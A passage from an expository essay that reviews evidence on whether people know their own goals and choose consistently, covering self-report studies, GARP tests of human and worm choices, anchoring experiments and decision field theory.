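where β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher value. If β is 10, someone who weighs fully will choose home A about 88 percent of the time. To test the procedure, the researchers ran it on choices by simulated decision-makers whose methods and weights they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 percent of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

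After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said whether they had used them. For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine that best fitted her choices. In two studies with homes, with 237 and 251 people, the average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86. In the study with films, with 235 people, the average was 0.57.

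About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them, and the smaller number who did the same in the film study, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported whether they had used each of the shortcuts, compared with about 17 percent by chance.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will accurately report how much size and price-like features influence their choice of home, because these are obvious and plausible reasons for choosing one. High accuracy alone would therefore not count against the theory. But it also predicts that observers will do equally well, so Morris and colleagues recruited 421 observers, paired each with an earlier participant, and showed them every choice that the participant had made. These observers had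 far more information than those in the study with Bellows, who had only a summary of the situation, and unlike the original participants, they earned a bonus for accuracy. Even so, their average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

People may have this advantage because they remember earlier choices or have theories about themselves that a stranger doesn't share, rather than because they look inward. Morris and colleagues doubt that such memories and theories explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their partner in age, race and so on did no better than other observers. But how someone knows her weights hardly matters for representing her values, as long as she can report them to a modeller.

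These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the task to 147 people working in decision science, who on average predicted a mean correlation of 0.44 for the home choices. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Individual participants nevertheless ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no personal trait the researchers measured predicted who would do well. Those traits included how much insight people think they have into themselves, measured by questionnaire, so a modeller can't judge much about how far to rely on someone's reports from her confidence in her self-knowledge.

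### Goals that nobody has listed

Morris and colleagues could find weights only for the attributes in their tables. Suppose Ana takes part in a version of the experiment about jobs. The table lists salary, hours and prestige, among other things, but does not mention her father. She cares about prestige only because he does, and her choices imply that it has a weight of 0.6. When the researchers ask how much prestige matters to her, she also rates it at 0.6. Her report matches the model, but neither includes her father, so both would overestimate how much prestige affects her choice when he won't hear about the job.

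If nothing in the table had been linked to what he admires, her goal might have gone undetected. It could have influenced a few choices that the model treated as mistakes, or had no influence because nobody would tell him which imaginary job she picked. Laboratory tasks that list the attributes therefore tend to leave out the goals that people would fail to list themselves.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that most real-life choices do not come with a table, and that people may be less aware of influences nobody has spelled out for them. They also note that people may prefer not to know about some of their motives, such as social biases. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in their review *Self-Knowledge*, distinguish this motivated ignorance from ignorance that arises because people lack access to much of what goes on in their minds. People have little reason to deceive themselves when choosing between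 kitchens, but they might when choosing a career.

To study motives that people do not report, psychologists show them pictures of social situations, ask them to write a story about each, and count themes such as success, friendship or influence over others. They call the motives measured this way implicit motives. In 1989 David McClelland and colleagues argued that implicit motives are distinct from the motives people attribute to themselves in questionnaires. In their two samples, of 55 and 54 students, the correlations between the two kinds of measure were −0.06 and 0.04.

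Later studies mostly agree. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples with 6,151 people. After corrections for sampling and measurement error, the overall correlation between the motives people report and the motives in their stories was 0.13, so differences in the first account for less than 2 percent of the differences in the second (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The correlation was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation, which is the desire for friendly relationships, and 0.04 for power. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* (Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss, 2013) found that the goals people set themselves correlate with the motives they report but not with the motives in their stories.

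On one reading, people have little idea how strongly they want achievement, friendship or power. Köllner and Schultheiss favour a version of this view, in which two separate brain systems influence behaviour. If the stories measure real motives, many people would give the wrong weights to some of their most general goals.

The two instruments may measure different things, and a person could be aware of both, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that people are unaware of their motives. Someone may enjoy mastering difficult tasks without thinking of herself as ambitious, and she might report that enjoyment if a questionnaire asked about it. Köllner and Schultheiss mention a similar gap in research on impulsivity, where questionnaires and laboratory tasks correlate at only about 0.10, and the researchers who found it concluded that the two should not share a name. Correlations in individual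 studies of motives also vary widely, from −0.21 to 0.61, and earlier studies tended to find higher ones.

Another problem is that people may know they want power but be unwilling to admit it, since many regard the desire as unattractive. This would lower the correlation for power even if everyone were aware of their own motives. Köllner and Schultheiss expected a lower correlation for power for roughly this reason, but their estimates are too imprecise to show that power differs from the other two motives.

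Older experiments also found gaps between what people do and how strongly they say they feel. Nisbett and Wilson describe one in which people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat was fake and did not speed up when a snake appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds meant nothing, yet they did not report being less afraid. In most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, an experiment changed people's behaviour without significantly changing what they said about their feelings or motives. Here too, people misjudged how strong a motive was, or how it had changed, but they knew they had it, just as everyone in the snake study knew they were afraid of snakes.

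Psychologists have shown convincingly that people miss influences on particular choices and are often wrong about where their preferences came from. People seem to know the weight they give some goals better than others. They can be very accurate about how much they value features of homes and films listed in a table, but their reports of broad motives barely match other measures of those motives.

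Evidence that people have goals they cannot report at all is much weaker. To find such a goal in Ana, an experimenter would have to vary whether and how her father hears about her choices, and show that she chooses differently whenever he will hear. Ana would also have to sincerely deny, when asked directly, that his opinion matters to her. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that the position of the stockings affected their choices, but the position was not something they wanted. The people squeezing for coins were pursuing a goal they could easily have named. Neither experiment shows how common people like Ana are.

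## Do people choose as if a single utility function lay behind their choices?

Someone who cannot say what she wants may still choose as if she were maximising one utility function. Economists can test this without asking her anything, by recording what she chooses at different prices and looking for inconsistent choices.

### A test for contradictory choices

Suppose Ana spends £5 a week on cherries and grapes at a market stall. In the first week, cherries cost £1 per 100 grams and grapes cost 50p, and she buys 400 grams of cherries and 200 grams of grapes. In the second week, cherries cost 70p per 100 grams and grapes cost 90p, and she buys 200 grams of cherries and 400 grams of grapes.

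| | Cost of the first basket (400 g cherries, 200 g grapes) | Cost of the second basket (200 g cherries, 400 g grapes) | What Ana buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | £5.00 | £4.00 | First basket |
| Second week | £4.60 | £5.00 | Second basket |

In the first week, Ana could have bought the second basket and had £1 left for more fruit. She didn't, so any utility function that treats more fruit as better must rank the first basket above the second. In the second week, she could have bought the first basket and had 40p left, so the same function would also have to rank the second basket above the first, which is impossible.

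The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind. Let xᵢ be the basket someone buys on occasion i, let pᵢ be the prices that day, and let pᵢ · xⱼ be what basket xⱼ would cost at those prices. Buying xᵢ directly reveals a preference for it over xⱼ if

pᵢ · xᵢ ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ,

which means that she could have afforded xⱼ instead. Such preferences can also form a chain, from a first basket to a second and from the second to a third. GARP requires that if a chain leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ must have cost at least as much as xⱼ on the day she bought xⱼ. Ana violates GARP because the first basket cost only £4.60 on the day she spent £5 on the second.

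In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices like these satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of each good could have produced them all. Choices that satisfy GARP are consistent. The trivial utility function described earlier fits any behaviour, but Afriat's function has to rank baskets by their contents, so people can fail the test. But GARP doesn't test all of expected utility theory, because someone can satisfy it while violating Savage's axioms about uncertain outcomes.

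A single slip is enough to violate GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's efficiency index. It uses a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a choice as revealing a preference only if

e · pᵢ · xᵢ ≥ pᵢ · xⱼ.

With e at 0.9, for example, buying a £5 basket reveals a preference only over baskets that cost £4.50 or less. The index is the level to which e must fall for all contradictions to disappear. In the first week, the basket Ana turned down cost 80 percent of what she spent, and in the second week it cost 92 percent. Once e falls below 0.92, her second choice no longer reveals a preference and nothing contradicts her first, so her index is 0.92. Roughly speaking, she wasted 8 percent of her money in the second week, because the basket she had seemed to prefer cost 40p less.

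### How consistent are adults?

In the best-known large test, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose a spot on a line on a graph. Their choice set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. On one line in the instructions, for example, people could take 20 blue points and 41 red ones, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The slope of the line worked like a price, because it determined how many red points a participant gave up for each blue one. A computer then selected one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the researchers paid each person for one randomly selected round, at €0.25 a point.

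The average index was 0.881, meaning that budgets would have had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove all the contradictions. The economist Hal Varian had suggested 0.95 as a threshold for treating someone as a utility maximiser, and 45.2 percent of participants scored above it. Only 22.8 percent had no contradictions. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose points on the lines at random. The simulated people averaged 0.659, and only about 5 percent scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants.

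The index depends on a person's worst contradiction, so one large mistake can lower it more than many small ones. Choi and colleagues therefore also looked for the largest set of each person's choices that contained no contradictions. On average, that set included 22.4 of the 25 choices. So most people's choices were close to what some utility function would produce, but relatively few people's choices fitted one exactly.

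Scores also varied by age, averaging 0.920 among people under 35 and 0.843 among those aged 65 or over. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets instead of 25 and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves. Choi and colleagues also compared households with similar incomes, education and occupations. They found that a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the finances was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. This suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the experiment, though a correlation doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

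People can also make consistent choices that are hard to defend. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the price, gets a perfect score, because she chooses as if only blue points had value. But the computer is equally likely to pick either account, so when blue points are expensive she could have put the same money into red and had the same chance of a larger prize. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the colours swapped, and calculated the index for all 50 choices together. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733, which shows that some people who looked consistent were making such mistakes.

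### Steady goals and shifting goals

People make inconsistent choices for several reasons. Choi and colleagues mention slips of the hand, miscalculation and simple rules that work badly on some budgets. They also consider a hidden factor, ω, that affects how much a person values each outcome. The person's choices will still satisfy GARP if ω stays fixed, even if no observer knows what it is, but they may violate GARP if ω changes between choices.

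Ana's choice between teaching and research illustrates this, with new numbers for her values. Suppose teaching interests her slightly more than research, with values of 6 and 5. Research also brings her status, worth 3, but only when her colleagues will know about her choice. She therefore chooses teaching in private, by 6 to 5, but research in public, by 8 to 6.

An economist who records only the careers will see a contradiction. As with her father's admiration, splitting the outcomes removes it. Once the economist records whether her colleagues will know, one utility function covers all four outcomes:

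| | Colleagues will not know | Colleagues will know |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 6 | 6 |
| Research | 5 | 8 |

These numbers fit her choices whether or not Ana knows that she cares about status, as long as status is always worth 3.

Now suppose that Ana knows she wants status but feels torn about it. In some weeks status is worth 3 to her, and in others wanting it embarrasses her and it is worth only 0.5. When her colleagues will know, she chooses research in the first kind of week, by 8 to 6, and teaching in the second, by 6 to 5.5. The economist has already recorded whether her colleagues will know, so that distinction can't remove the contradiction. Her choices are inconsistent even though she could describe the conflict in detail.

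Awareness and consistency are therefore independent, so a person's score on a GARP test doesn't show whether she knows her own goals. In the Dutch experiment in particular, participants' hidden goals had little opportunity to affect their choices, because they were dividing points that they knew were worth money.

### The cost of describing options more finely

Adding "colleagues will know" to the outcomes made Ana's choices consistent, but each yes-or-no feature an economist adds doubles the number of outcomes that need a utility. Ten features, such as whether the post is close to home and whether a friend works there, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of each career. Nobody makes enough career choices in a lifetime to reveal a separate utility for each version. The economist can instead assume that each feature always adds the same amount of utility, so that ten features require only ten more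 numbers. But this assumption may be false, since being known for her research might add 3 to Ana's utility at a famous institute and nothing anywhere else.

Finer descriptions also make the test easier to pass. If cherries bought in different weeks count as different goods, Ana never turns down a basket that she buys on another occasion, so her purchases can't violate GARP. Likewise, every participant in the Dutch experiment would score 1 if a point counted as a different good in each round. The scores are informative because Choi and colleagues treated a point as the same good in every round, which is reasonable when it is always worth the same amount in euros.

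Splitting Ana's outcomes by whether her colleagues will know is easier to defend because, like the earlier split by whether her father hears, it leads to predictions that could be wrong. If her colleagues will find out with probability p, research has an expected utility of 5 + 3p, so she should choose it over teaching whenever p is above one third.

Even correct predictions don't show whether Ana wants her colleagues' respect or gets nervous when people are watching and picks whatever sounds impressive. If she is only nervous, counting publicity as part of the outcome is misleading, because it treats something that disturbs how she decides as part of what she gets.

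### Consistent choices without settled values

So far, Ana's values have existed before her choices. But people may also make up a value when first asked for one and then stick to it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported six experiments that they took to show this.

In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They said whether they would buy each one for the dollar amount formed by the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The researchers made some of these answers binding so that the students would take them seriously. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly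 rated wine above an ordinary one. The students seemed to know which products they preferred, but not how much any of them was worth to them.

The students may have been unsure how much they would benefit from a keyboard, so the other experiments used experiences that people could sample first. In one, 132 students listened to an unpleasant, high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for hearing sounds of different lengths. A computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had asked for less than that price heard the sound and was paid that price. Asking for more than their true minimum could therefore only make students miss a payment they would have accepted.

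Students who had started with 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40. The gap did not shrink over nine rounds, even though many had heard the sound several times by then. Both groups still asked for more money for longer sounds. The average price across all students rose from 28 cents for 10 seconds to 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute. An economist who saw only this increase might conclude that each student knew what a minute of unpleasant noise was worth to her.

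Another experiment shows how the first answer can shape the rest. Ninety students priced sounds lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds, in rising or falling order. Those who began with 100 seconds asked for $3.78, and those who began with 600 seconds asked for $5.16, a small difference for a sound six times as long. But the students then set their later prices relative to their first. By the end, the rising group wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds, and the falling group wanted only $2.01 for 100 seconds.

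Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often begin with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one, so at $25 she could accept or refuse either. Once she agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she can infer that the rare one must be worth more than $25, and she remembers this when she next chooses. A person who remembered all her choices and cared about transitivity would never violate it, even if her first choice was arbitrary. Her choices would fit a utility function, but that function would not have existed before she began to choose.

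This is a different problem from having goals one is unaware of, because a student may know all her motives for wanting a keyboard and still have no exact price in mind. Students who had seen higher numbers asked for more money to hear the sound, but they ranked it no higher than other students did among annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The arbitrary starting point also affected choices that did not involve money. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered three minutes of the sound would put up with an average of 162 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 82 seconds for those who had first considered one minute.

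In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers argue that people sometimes can't reliably tell whether even a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant. If so, the arbitrary part of a valuation may include whether someone should pay for an experience or be paid for it, as well as the amount.

### Do the anchoring results hold up?

Later researchers have found smaller effects of arbitrary starting numbers, known as anchors. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment with products in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their participants pressed a key to generate a random number, said whether they would sell each of six products at that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept.

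In the 2003 experiment, the correlations between people's anchors and their valuations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In the new one, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. The new experiment had 79 usable participants instead of 55. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked other participants how much they would pay for similar products, the correlations were all close to zero. They also found no effect of anchors on how people valued lotteries.

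Their experiments differed from the original in using a laboratory instead of a classroom, mostly undergraduates instead of business students, and some different products. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that such changes might explain the weaker results, but in that case the original effect is less general than it seemed. Their first experiment also showed a hint of an effect, since for all six products people with the highest anchors asked for more on average than people with the lowest.

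*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of anchoring and found a moderate effect overall, smaller than in the early research. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. Effects were larger outside the laboratory, and larger when the anchor wasn't random. Some non-random anchors were prices that another buyer had supposedly paid. Someone who changes her valuation after seeing such a price may be learning about the product, so her response needn't mean that her values are arbitrary.

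The threefold differences of 2003 are therefore a poor guide to how unsettled people's values usually are. But the replications don't refute the argument about consistency, since even a small arbitrary component can persist once someone tries to make her later choices agree with her first. Ana's choices could be perfectly consistent whether or not she had a value before she was first asked. To find out if she did, an economist would have to compare her with similar people who were asked different questions first.

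### Changing choices with fixed values

Conversely, someone whose values are fixed can choose inconsistently. In decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, this inconsistency comes from shifting attention. According to the theory, a person thinks about one consideration at a time while she decides, and each consideration pushes her towards the option that does better on it. The pushes add up, and she chooses once their total reaches a threshold. The original theory dealt with the possible outcomes of gambles, and psychologists later extended it to options with several features.

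For a choice between two options, a simple version is

P(t + 1) = (1 − s) · P(t) + V(t),

where P(t) is how far she currently leans towards the first option, V(t) is that option's advantage on whatever she is thinking about, and s is how quickly earlier impressions fade. The full theory also adds random variation.

Suppose Ana is choosing between research and teaching, and her colleagues will know which she chooses. Positive values of V and P favour research. V is 3 when she thinks about status and −1 when she thinks about interest, because research is worth 5 for interest and teaching is worth 6. P starts at 0, her impressions don't fade, and she chooses research if P reaches 3 or teaching if it reaches −3. If she thinks about status first, she chooses research immediately. If her first three thoughts are about interest, she chooses teaching.

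The chance that she ends up teaching depends on how often she thinks about status and how high the threshold is:

| Chance of thinking about status at each step | Threshold | Chance of choosing teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 14% |
| 1/4 | 3 | 53% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 50% |

In all three cases, interest and status are worth as much to Ana as they were before. When she thinks about status half as often, she goes from usually choosing research to choosing teaching slightly more than half the time. When her threshold is lower, as it might be under time pressure, she chooses on her first thought alone.

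An economist who saw only her choices might conclude that she had come to care less about status. Including what she was attending to in the description of each outcome would be a poor remedy, because research gives her the same things whatever she was thinking about when she chose it. The economist could instead vary how long she has to decide, or what she sees first. If her choices change under a deadline but return to the earlier pattern when the economist removes it, a shift in attention is a better explanation than a change in values.

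The theory doesn't specify how much attention people should give to status. If Ana chooses research when she often thinks about her colleagues and teaching when she rarely does, the theory can explain both choices but can't determine which better reflects what she values.

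## Do simpler organisms fit the model better than people do?

If people can choose consistently without knowing their goals, an animal with no self-knowledge might too. It might be more consistent than people, since it wants fewer things and has less to think about when choosing. The simplest animal given the economists' consistency test is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons.

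### A worm's choice between two foods

The worm *C. elegans* lives in rotting plants and eats bacteria. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) offered worms two species of bacteria, one of which is the better food because worms grow somewhat faster on it.

The researchers used gentle suction to hold each worm by its middle in a tiny channel where two streams of liquid met, each carrying one of the foods. The worm's head stayed free and swung from side to side, as it does during crawling, so its mouth kept passing from one stream to the other. A worm swallows by contracting a muscular pump in its throat. Electrodes recorded each contraction and a camera showed where the mouth was, so the researchers could count how many times the worm swallowed each food in 12 minutes.

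Swallows play the role of money in this experiment. If a stream holds twice as many bacteria per drop, each swallow brings in twice as many, and each one costs the worm half as much effort. Katzen and colleagues therefore defined the price of a food as

price = 1 / density.

Each swallow a worm takes from one stream is one it can't take from the other, so it has to trade the two foods off against each other. The researchers diluted or concentrated the streams to create seven budgets, which differed in how much of one food the worm had to give up to get more of the other.

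They tested 203 worms, each on only one budget, because a worm's preferences might change once it was full. Of these, 104 had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods. The other 99 had eaten only ordinary laboratory bacteria.

When the two foods were equally dense, both groups spent more than half of their swallows on the better one, and the trained worms favoured it more strongly. The better food's share of swallows rose with its density relative to the other food, and when it was dilute enough both groups ate mostly the poorer food. Katzen and colleagues then averaged the worms' choices on each budget and checked the averages against GARP, the consistency test that economists use on shoppers. They found no contradictions in either group.

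A utility function that economists often use for human consumers also fitted the averages well. If h is the amount of the better food and m the amount of the poorer one, it is

U = (β · h^ρ + (1 − β) · m^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where β is the weight of the better food and ρ shows how easily one food can replace the other. Suppose β is 0.5. If ρ is 1, four units of one food and none of the other have a utility of 2, and so do two units of each. If ρ is 0.5, four units and none have a utility of only (0.5 × √4)² = 1, while two of each still have a utility of 2, so a mixed meal is better. Both numbers were higher for the trained worms. They gave more weight to the better food and lost less by eating mostly one thing.

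### How hard was the test?

Most of the Dutch adults tested by Choi and colleagues contradicted themselves at least once, but the worms took a much easier test. When there are only two goods, any inconsistent set of choices includes two that contradict each other directly, so a test with more pairs of choices gives more chances for a contradiction. Each Dutch participant made 25 choices, which form 300 pairs, while the worms' seven budgets form only 21. Katzen and colleagues calculated that an animal choosing at random would pass their test 87 percent of the time.

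They therefore considered a stricter set of 11 budgets, which a random chooser would pass only 6 percent of the time. Using the pattern from the first seven budgets, they estimated that worms would pass with a probability of at least 0.98, but they didn't run worms on the stricter set.

A more basic problem is that each worm faced only one budget, so no worm could make inconsistent choices. Averages can be consistent even if individuals are not. If worms divided their swallows at random, one might spend 10 percent on the better food and another 80 percent, but the average over many worms would be about half, whatever the prices. Always spending half the budget on each food maximises the utility function h × m, so these averages would satisfy GARP even though no worm had responded to price or quality.

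The real worms did respond to both, which is good evidence that their choices were orderly. Passing GARP adds little to that evidence. Katzen and colleagues first submitted their paper under a title claiming that the worm chooses "exactly as if" it were maximising utility. After three reviewers had assessed the paper, the published title left out "exactly".

### How a worm can pass without comparing meals

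Katzen and colleagues also proved that, with two goods, anyone who never spends a smaller share of their budget on a good when it becomes relatively cheaper will satisfy GARP. Suppose that a worm taking all its swallows from one stream could get 2 units of the better food or 4 of the poorer food on one budget, and 4 of the better or 2 of the poorer on another. Its choices can contradict each other only if it takes at least two thirds of its swallows from the better food on the first budget and no more than one third on the second. The better food is denser on the second budget, so a worm that takes more of its swallows from that food when it is denser can't contradict itself in this way.

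The worms followed this pattern by moving their heads. They swallowed at about the same rate in both streams but kept their mouths in one for longer. Katzen and colleagues suggest that neurons which detect chemicals make the head bend further towards the more attractive side. If so, the worm only has to adjust each bend to what it senses and doesn't have to rank one whole meal above another. People can avoid contradictory choices in other ways. Katzen and colleagues give the example of a person who did so even though the share they spent on a good did not rise steadily as it became cheaper.

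The researchers looked for signs of utility in AWC, one of the 12 pairs of neurons that sense food. These neurons became active when the food changed from the better one to the poorer one, and more so in trained worms. But across the seven budgets, their activity didn't track the utility of what the worms ate, their preference for the better food, or any of the many other economic quantities tested. It was strongest when the foods were about equally dense, and so density gave no clue to which was better. Other neurons may represent value, but so far we can say only that the worms choose as if they had a utility function.

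According to *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (2025), worms also devalue food that is harder to eat, much as economic models predict. The cause may be equally simple. The proposed mechanism is that worms leave patches of different foods at different rates.

### What is the worm maximising?

The fitted function doesn't reveal what the worm is trying to achieve. Katzen and colleagues considered three likely goals for the worm and rejected all of them:

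- If it were maximising how much of the better food it ate, it would have stayed in that stream on every budget.
- If it were maximising its total food, it would have eaten only from the denser stream.
- If it were maximising growth, it would also have chosen the denser stream whenever the densities differed, because worms grow only slightly faster on the better food.

The worms always ate some of each food. The two foods might contain different nutrients, or a worm might benefit from checking the other stream for something better. Or it may be unable to swing its head back quickly enough to stay on one side. In that case, the extra utility that the function assigns to mixed meals partly reflects the head's momentum.

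### Simple organisms that choose inconsistently

Worms are less consistent in some other tests. As Katzen and colleagues report, a 2019 study by Iwanir and colleagues found that worms' preferences between pairs of attractive odours were generally transitive, but with many exceptions. In the same year, Cohen and colleagues tested whether adding a third option changed worms' preferences between two others. Usually it didn't, but again there were many exceptions. No single utility function can produce these exceptions. If A has more utility than B, adding C can lead the worm to choose C, but it can't give B more utility than A.

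Even an organism with no neurons can make this mistake. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found that slime moulds ranked pairs of foods transitively, but that their preference between two foods could depend on which other food was available.

Some animals are very consistent when they choose between two options. Male fruit flies showed no circular preferences among females from ten inbred strains. But Katzen and colleagues point out that such choices don't involve amounts, so they can't show how much of one thing an animal would give up for another.

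Kanazawa (2020) argues that animals as distant from us as ants and locusts share many of the biases that psychologists have found in people. If so, simplicity alone doesn't make an organism consistent.

### Why a complex mind might be less consistent

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that simpler animals should obey the axioms of rational choice more easily than people do. On this view, people violate the axioms partly because they respond to more things than simpler animals do, not just because they lack the computing power to follow them. He gave three reasons.

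People are sensitive to context. Suppose a friend offers Ana cake. She takes a slice when there are two left, but when there is only one she takes nothing, because it would be rude to finish the cake. An observer who records only "cake" and "nothing" will conclude that adding a second, identical slice reversed her preference. The observer could fix this by treating "taking the last slice" as a separate option, but only someone who knows the rule of politeness would think to do so. A worm doesn't care how its eating looks to others, so we can model its choices without this distinction.

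Another reason is that people value actions for what they symbolise. Ana might refuse a well-paid job at a tobacco company even if somebody else would take it and the company would sell as many cigarettes. A utility function over her income and the number of smokers would wrongly predict that she accepts. The modeller can assign utility to the refusal itself, but should check that the revised function also predicts her other choices, such as whether she refuses a job with an arms manufacturer.

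Stanovich's third reason is that people evaluate their own desires. A smoker may prefer smoking (S) to not smoking (N) while wishing that she had the opposite preference:

S ≻ N, but (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N).

These two rankings don't contradict each other, because one compares actions and the other compares preferences. But if she acts on her desire some days and on her opinion of it other days, her choices will be inconsistent. An animal that has desires but no opinions about them can't have this conflict.

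Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, describes the kind of animal research that impressed Stanovich. In a 2007 experiment by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, chimpanzees played a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The chimpanzees almost always proposed selfish divisions and accepted almost any offer above zero. People often reject low offers because they consider them unfair.

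But rejecting unfair offers doesn't violate the axioms. Suppose each dollar adds 1 to someone's utility and accepting an unfair offer subtracts 4. She will refuse $2 out of $10, because 2 − 4 is less than the 0 she gets by refusing, but accept an even split of $5. The same utility function explains both choices. The chimpanzees came closer than people to maximising their own rewards, but this doesn't show that they were more consistent.

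### Three meanings of "rational"

Zilhão thinks that Stanovich's argument runs together different meanings of "rational", which the biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished in 2006:

- Psychological rationality concerns the beliefs and desires behind behaviour and, on some accounts, how well an agent reasons from them.
- Economic rationality is consistent choice of the kind that some utility function could produce.
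- Biological rationality is behaviour that maximises inclusive fitness, which roughly means the success of an animal's genes, including copies carried by its relatives.

On Zilhão's reading, Stanovich assumes that natural selection makes animals biologically rational and that biologically rational animals are normally economically rational too. People are often economically irrational, and Stanovich attributes this exception to the complexity of human minds. Zilhão replies that biological rationality does not straightforwardly lead to economic rationality in other animals either.

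An animal that consistently maximises its fitness is, in a trivial sense, consistently maximising something. But its choices between foods can look inconsistent if we record only what it eats. A bird might do best by eating juicy berries rather than seeds when it is thirsty, and seeds rather than berries when it is hungry. Recording its thirst and hunger too would remove the apparent contradiction, but Zilhão warns that repeated adjustments of this kind become ad hoc. Models of people have the same problem, so he sees no reason to treat humans as an exception.

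The worm in the channel suggests that an animal can also be economically rational without maximising its fitness. Its average choices were economically rational, but they don't seem to have maximised its fitness, at least as far as food was concerned. Katzen and colleagues stress that passing GARP neither requires psychological rationality nor shows that an animal has it.

Zilhão gives good reason to doubt that evolution makes animals consistent by default, but this doesn't refute Stanovich's three reasons, which don't depend on evolution. If an animal responds only to how hard food is to get and how good it is, an observer is less likely to leave out something that matters to it. So the worm may appear to fit the model better than people do partly because its options are easier to describe.

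### Why would animals evolve preferences?

If a worm can choose consistently just by adjusting how it bends its head, it is unclear why any animal would need to represent how much things are worth. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that such representations help animals select actions efficiently. He calls these representations preferences, by which he means states of the nervous system and not just rankings that fit behaviour. An animal doesn't have to be conscious of them.

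Many animals can manage some of their behaviour without preferences in this sense. Some sea slugs will eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if they didn't release a hormone that suppresses feeding while they lay them. Because of the hormone, the slug doesn't have to represent its eggs as bad food.

A fixed order of priorities also takes few resources to run, but it makes trade-offs impossible. If drinking always comes before eating, an animal will give up a large meal for a sip of water. An animal that represents the value of both can take the meal when it is hungry enough and only slightly thirsty. Spurrett expects natural selection to favour preferences when the same muscles can serve several purposes, when simple cues are a poor guide to what to do, and when the benefits outweigh the resources needed to produce and use the representations. Evolution also has to be able to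 reach a suitable design from the animal's existing one.

He cites experiments in which monkeys chose between targets by looking at them and received juice or water as a reward. Before each eye movement, activity in the neurons that controlled it varied with the reward the monkey could expect. Compared with the worm's head movements, this activity is a much closer match for the idea that a utility function describes states that cause choices.

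According to Spurrett, however, even animals with real preferences will not follow the axioms perfectly. Neurons can carry only a limited amount of information, so they tend to represent values relative to a changing baseline. Adding a poor option can then shrink the represented difference between two better ones, so an animal might confuse them more often. Animals may also save effort by choosing first between broad activities, such as foraging and resting, without comparing every food with every place to rest. Different parts of the brain may also evaluate actions separately and sometimes conflict. An animal that represents values may therefore be less consistent than one that follows a simple rule in a simple setting.

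It isn't clear whether worms have preferences of this kind. Spurrett treats the ability to learn from rewards as a sign of them. In 2018 he described nematodes, the group that includes *C. elegans*, as apparently unable to learn through reinforcement. Katzen and colleagues later found that experience of the two foods changed worms' preferences, but not in mutants with very little dopamine, a chemical that helps many animals learn about rewards. The worms may have learned to associate each food's smell with its benefits, but the researchers can't rule out simpler explanations, such as the worms becoming more sensitive to one smell and less sensitive to another.

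### Does self-knowledge explain the difference?

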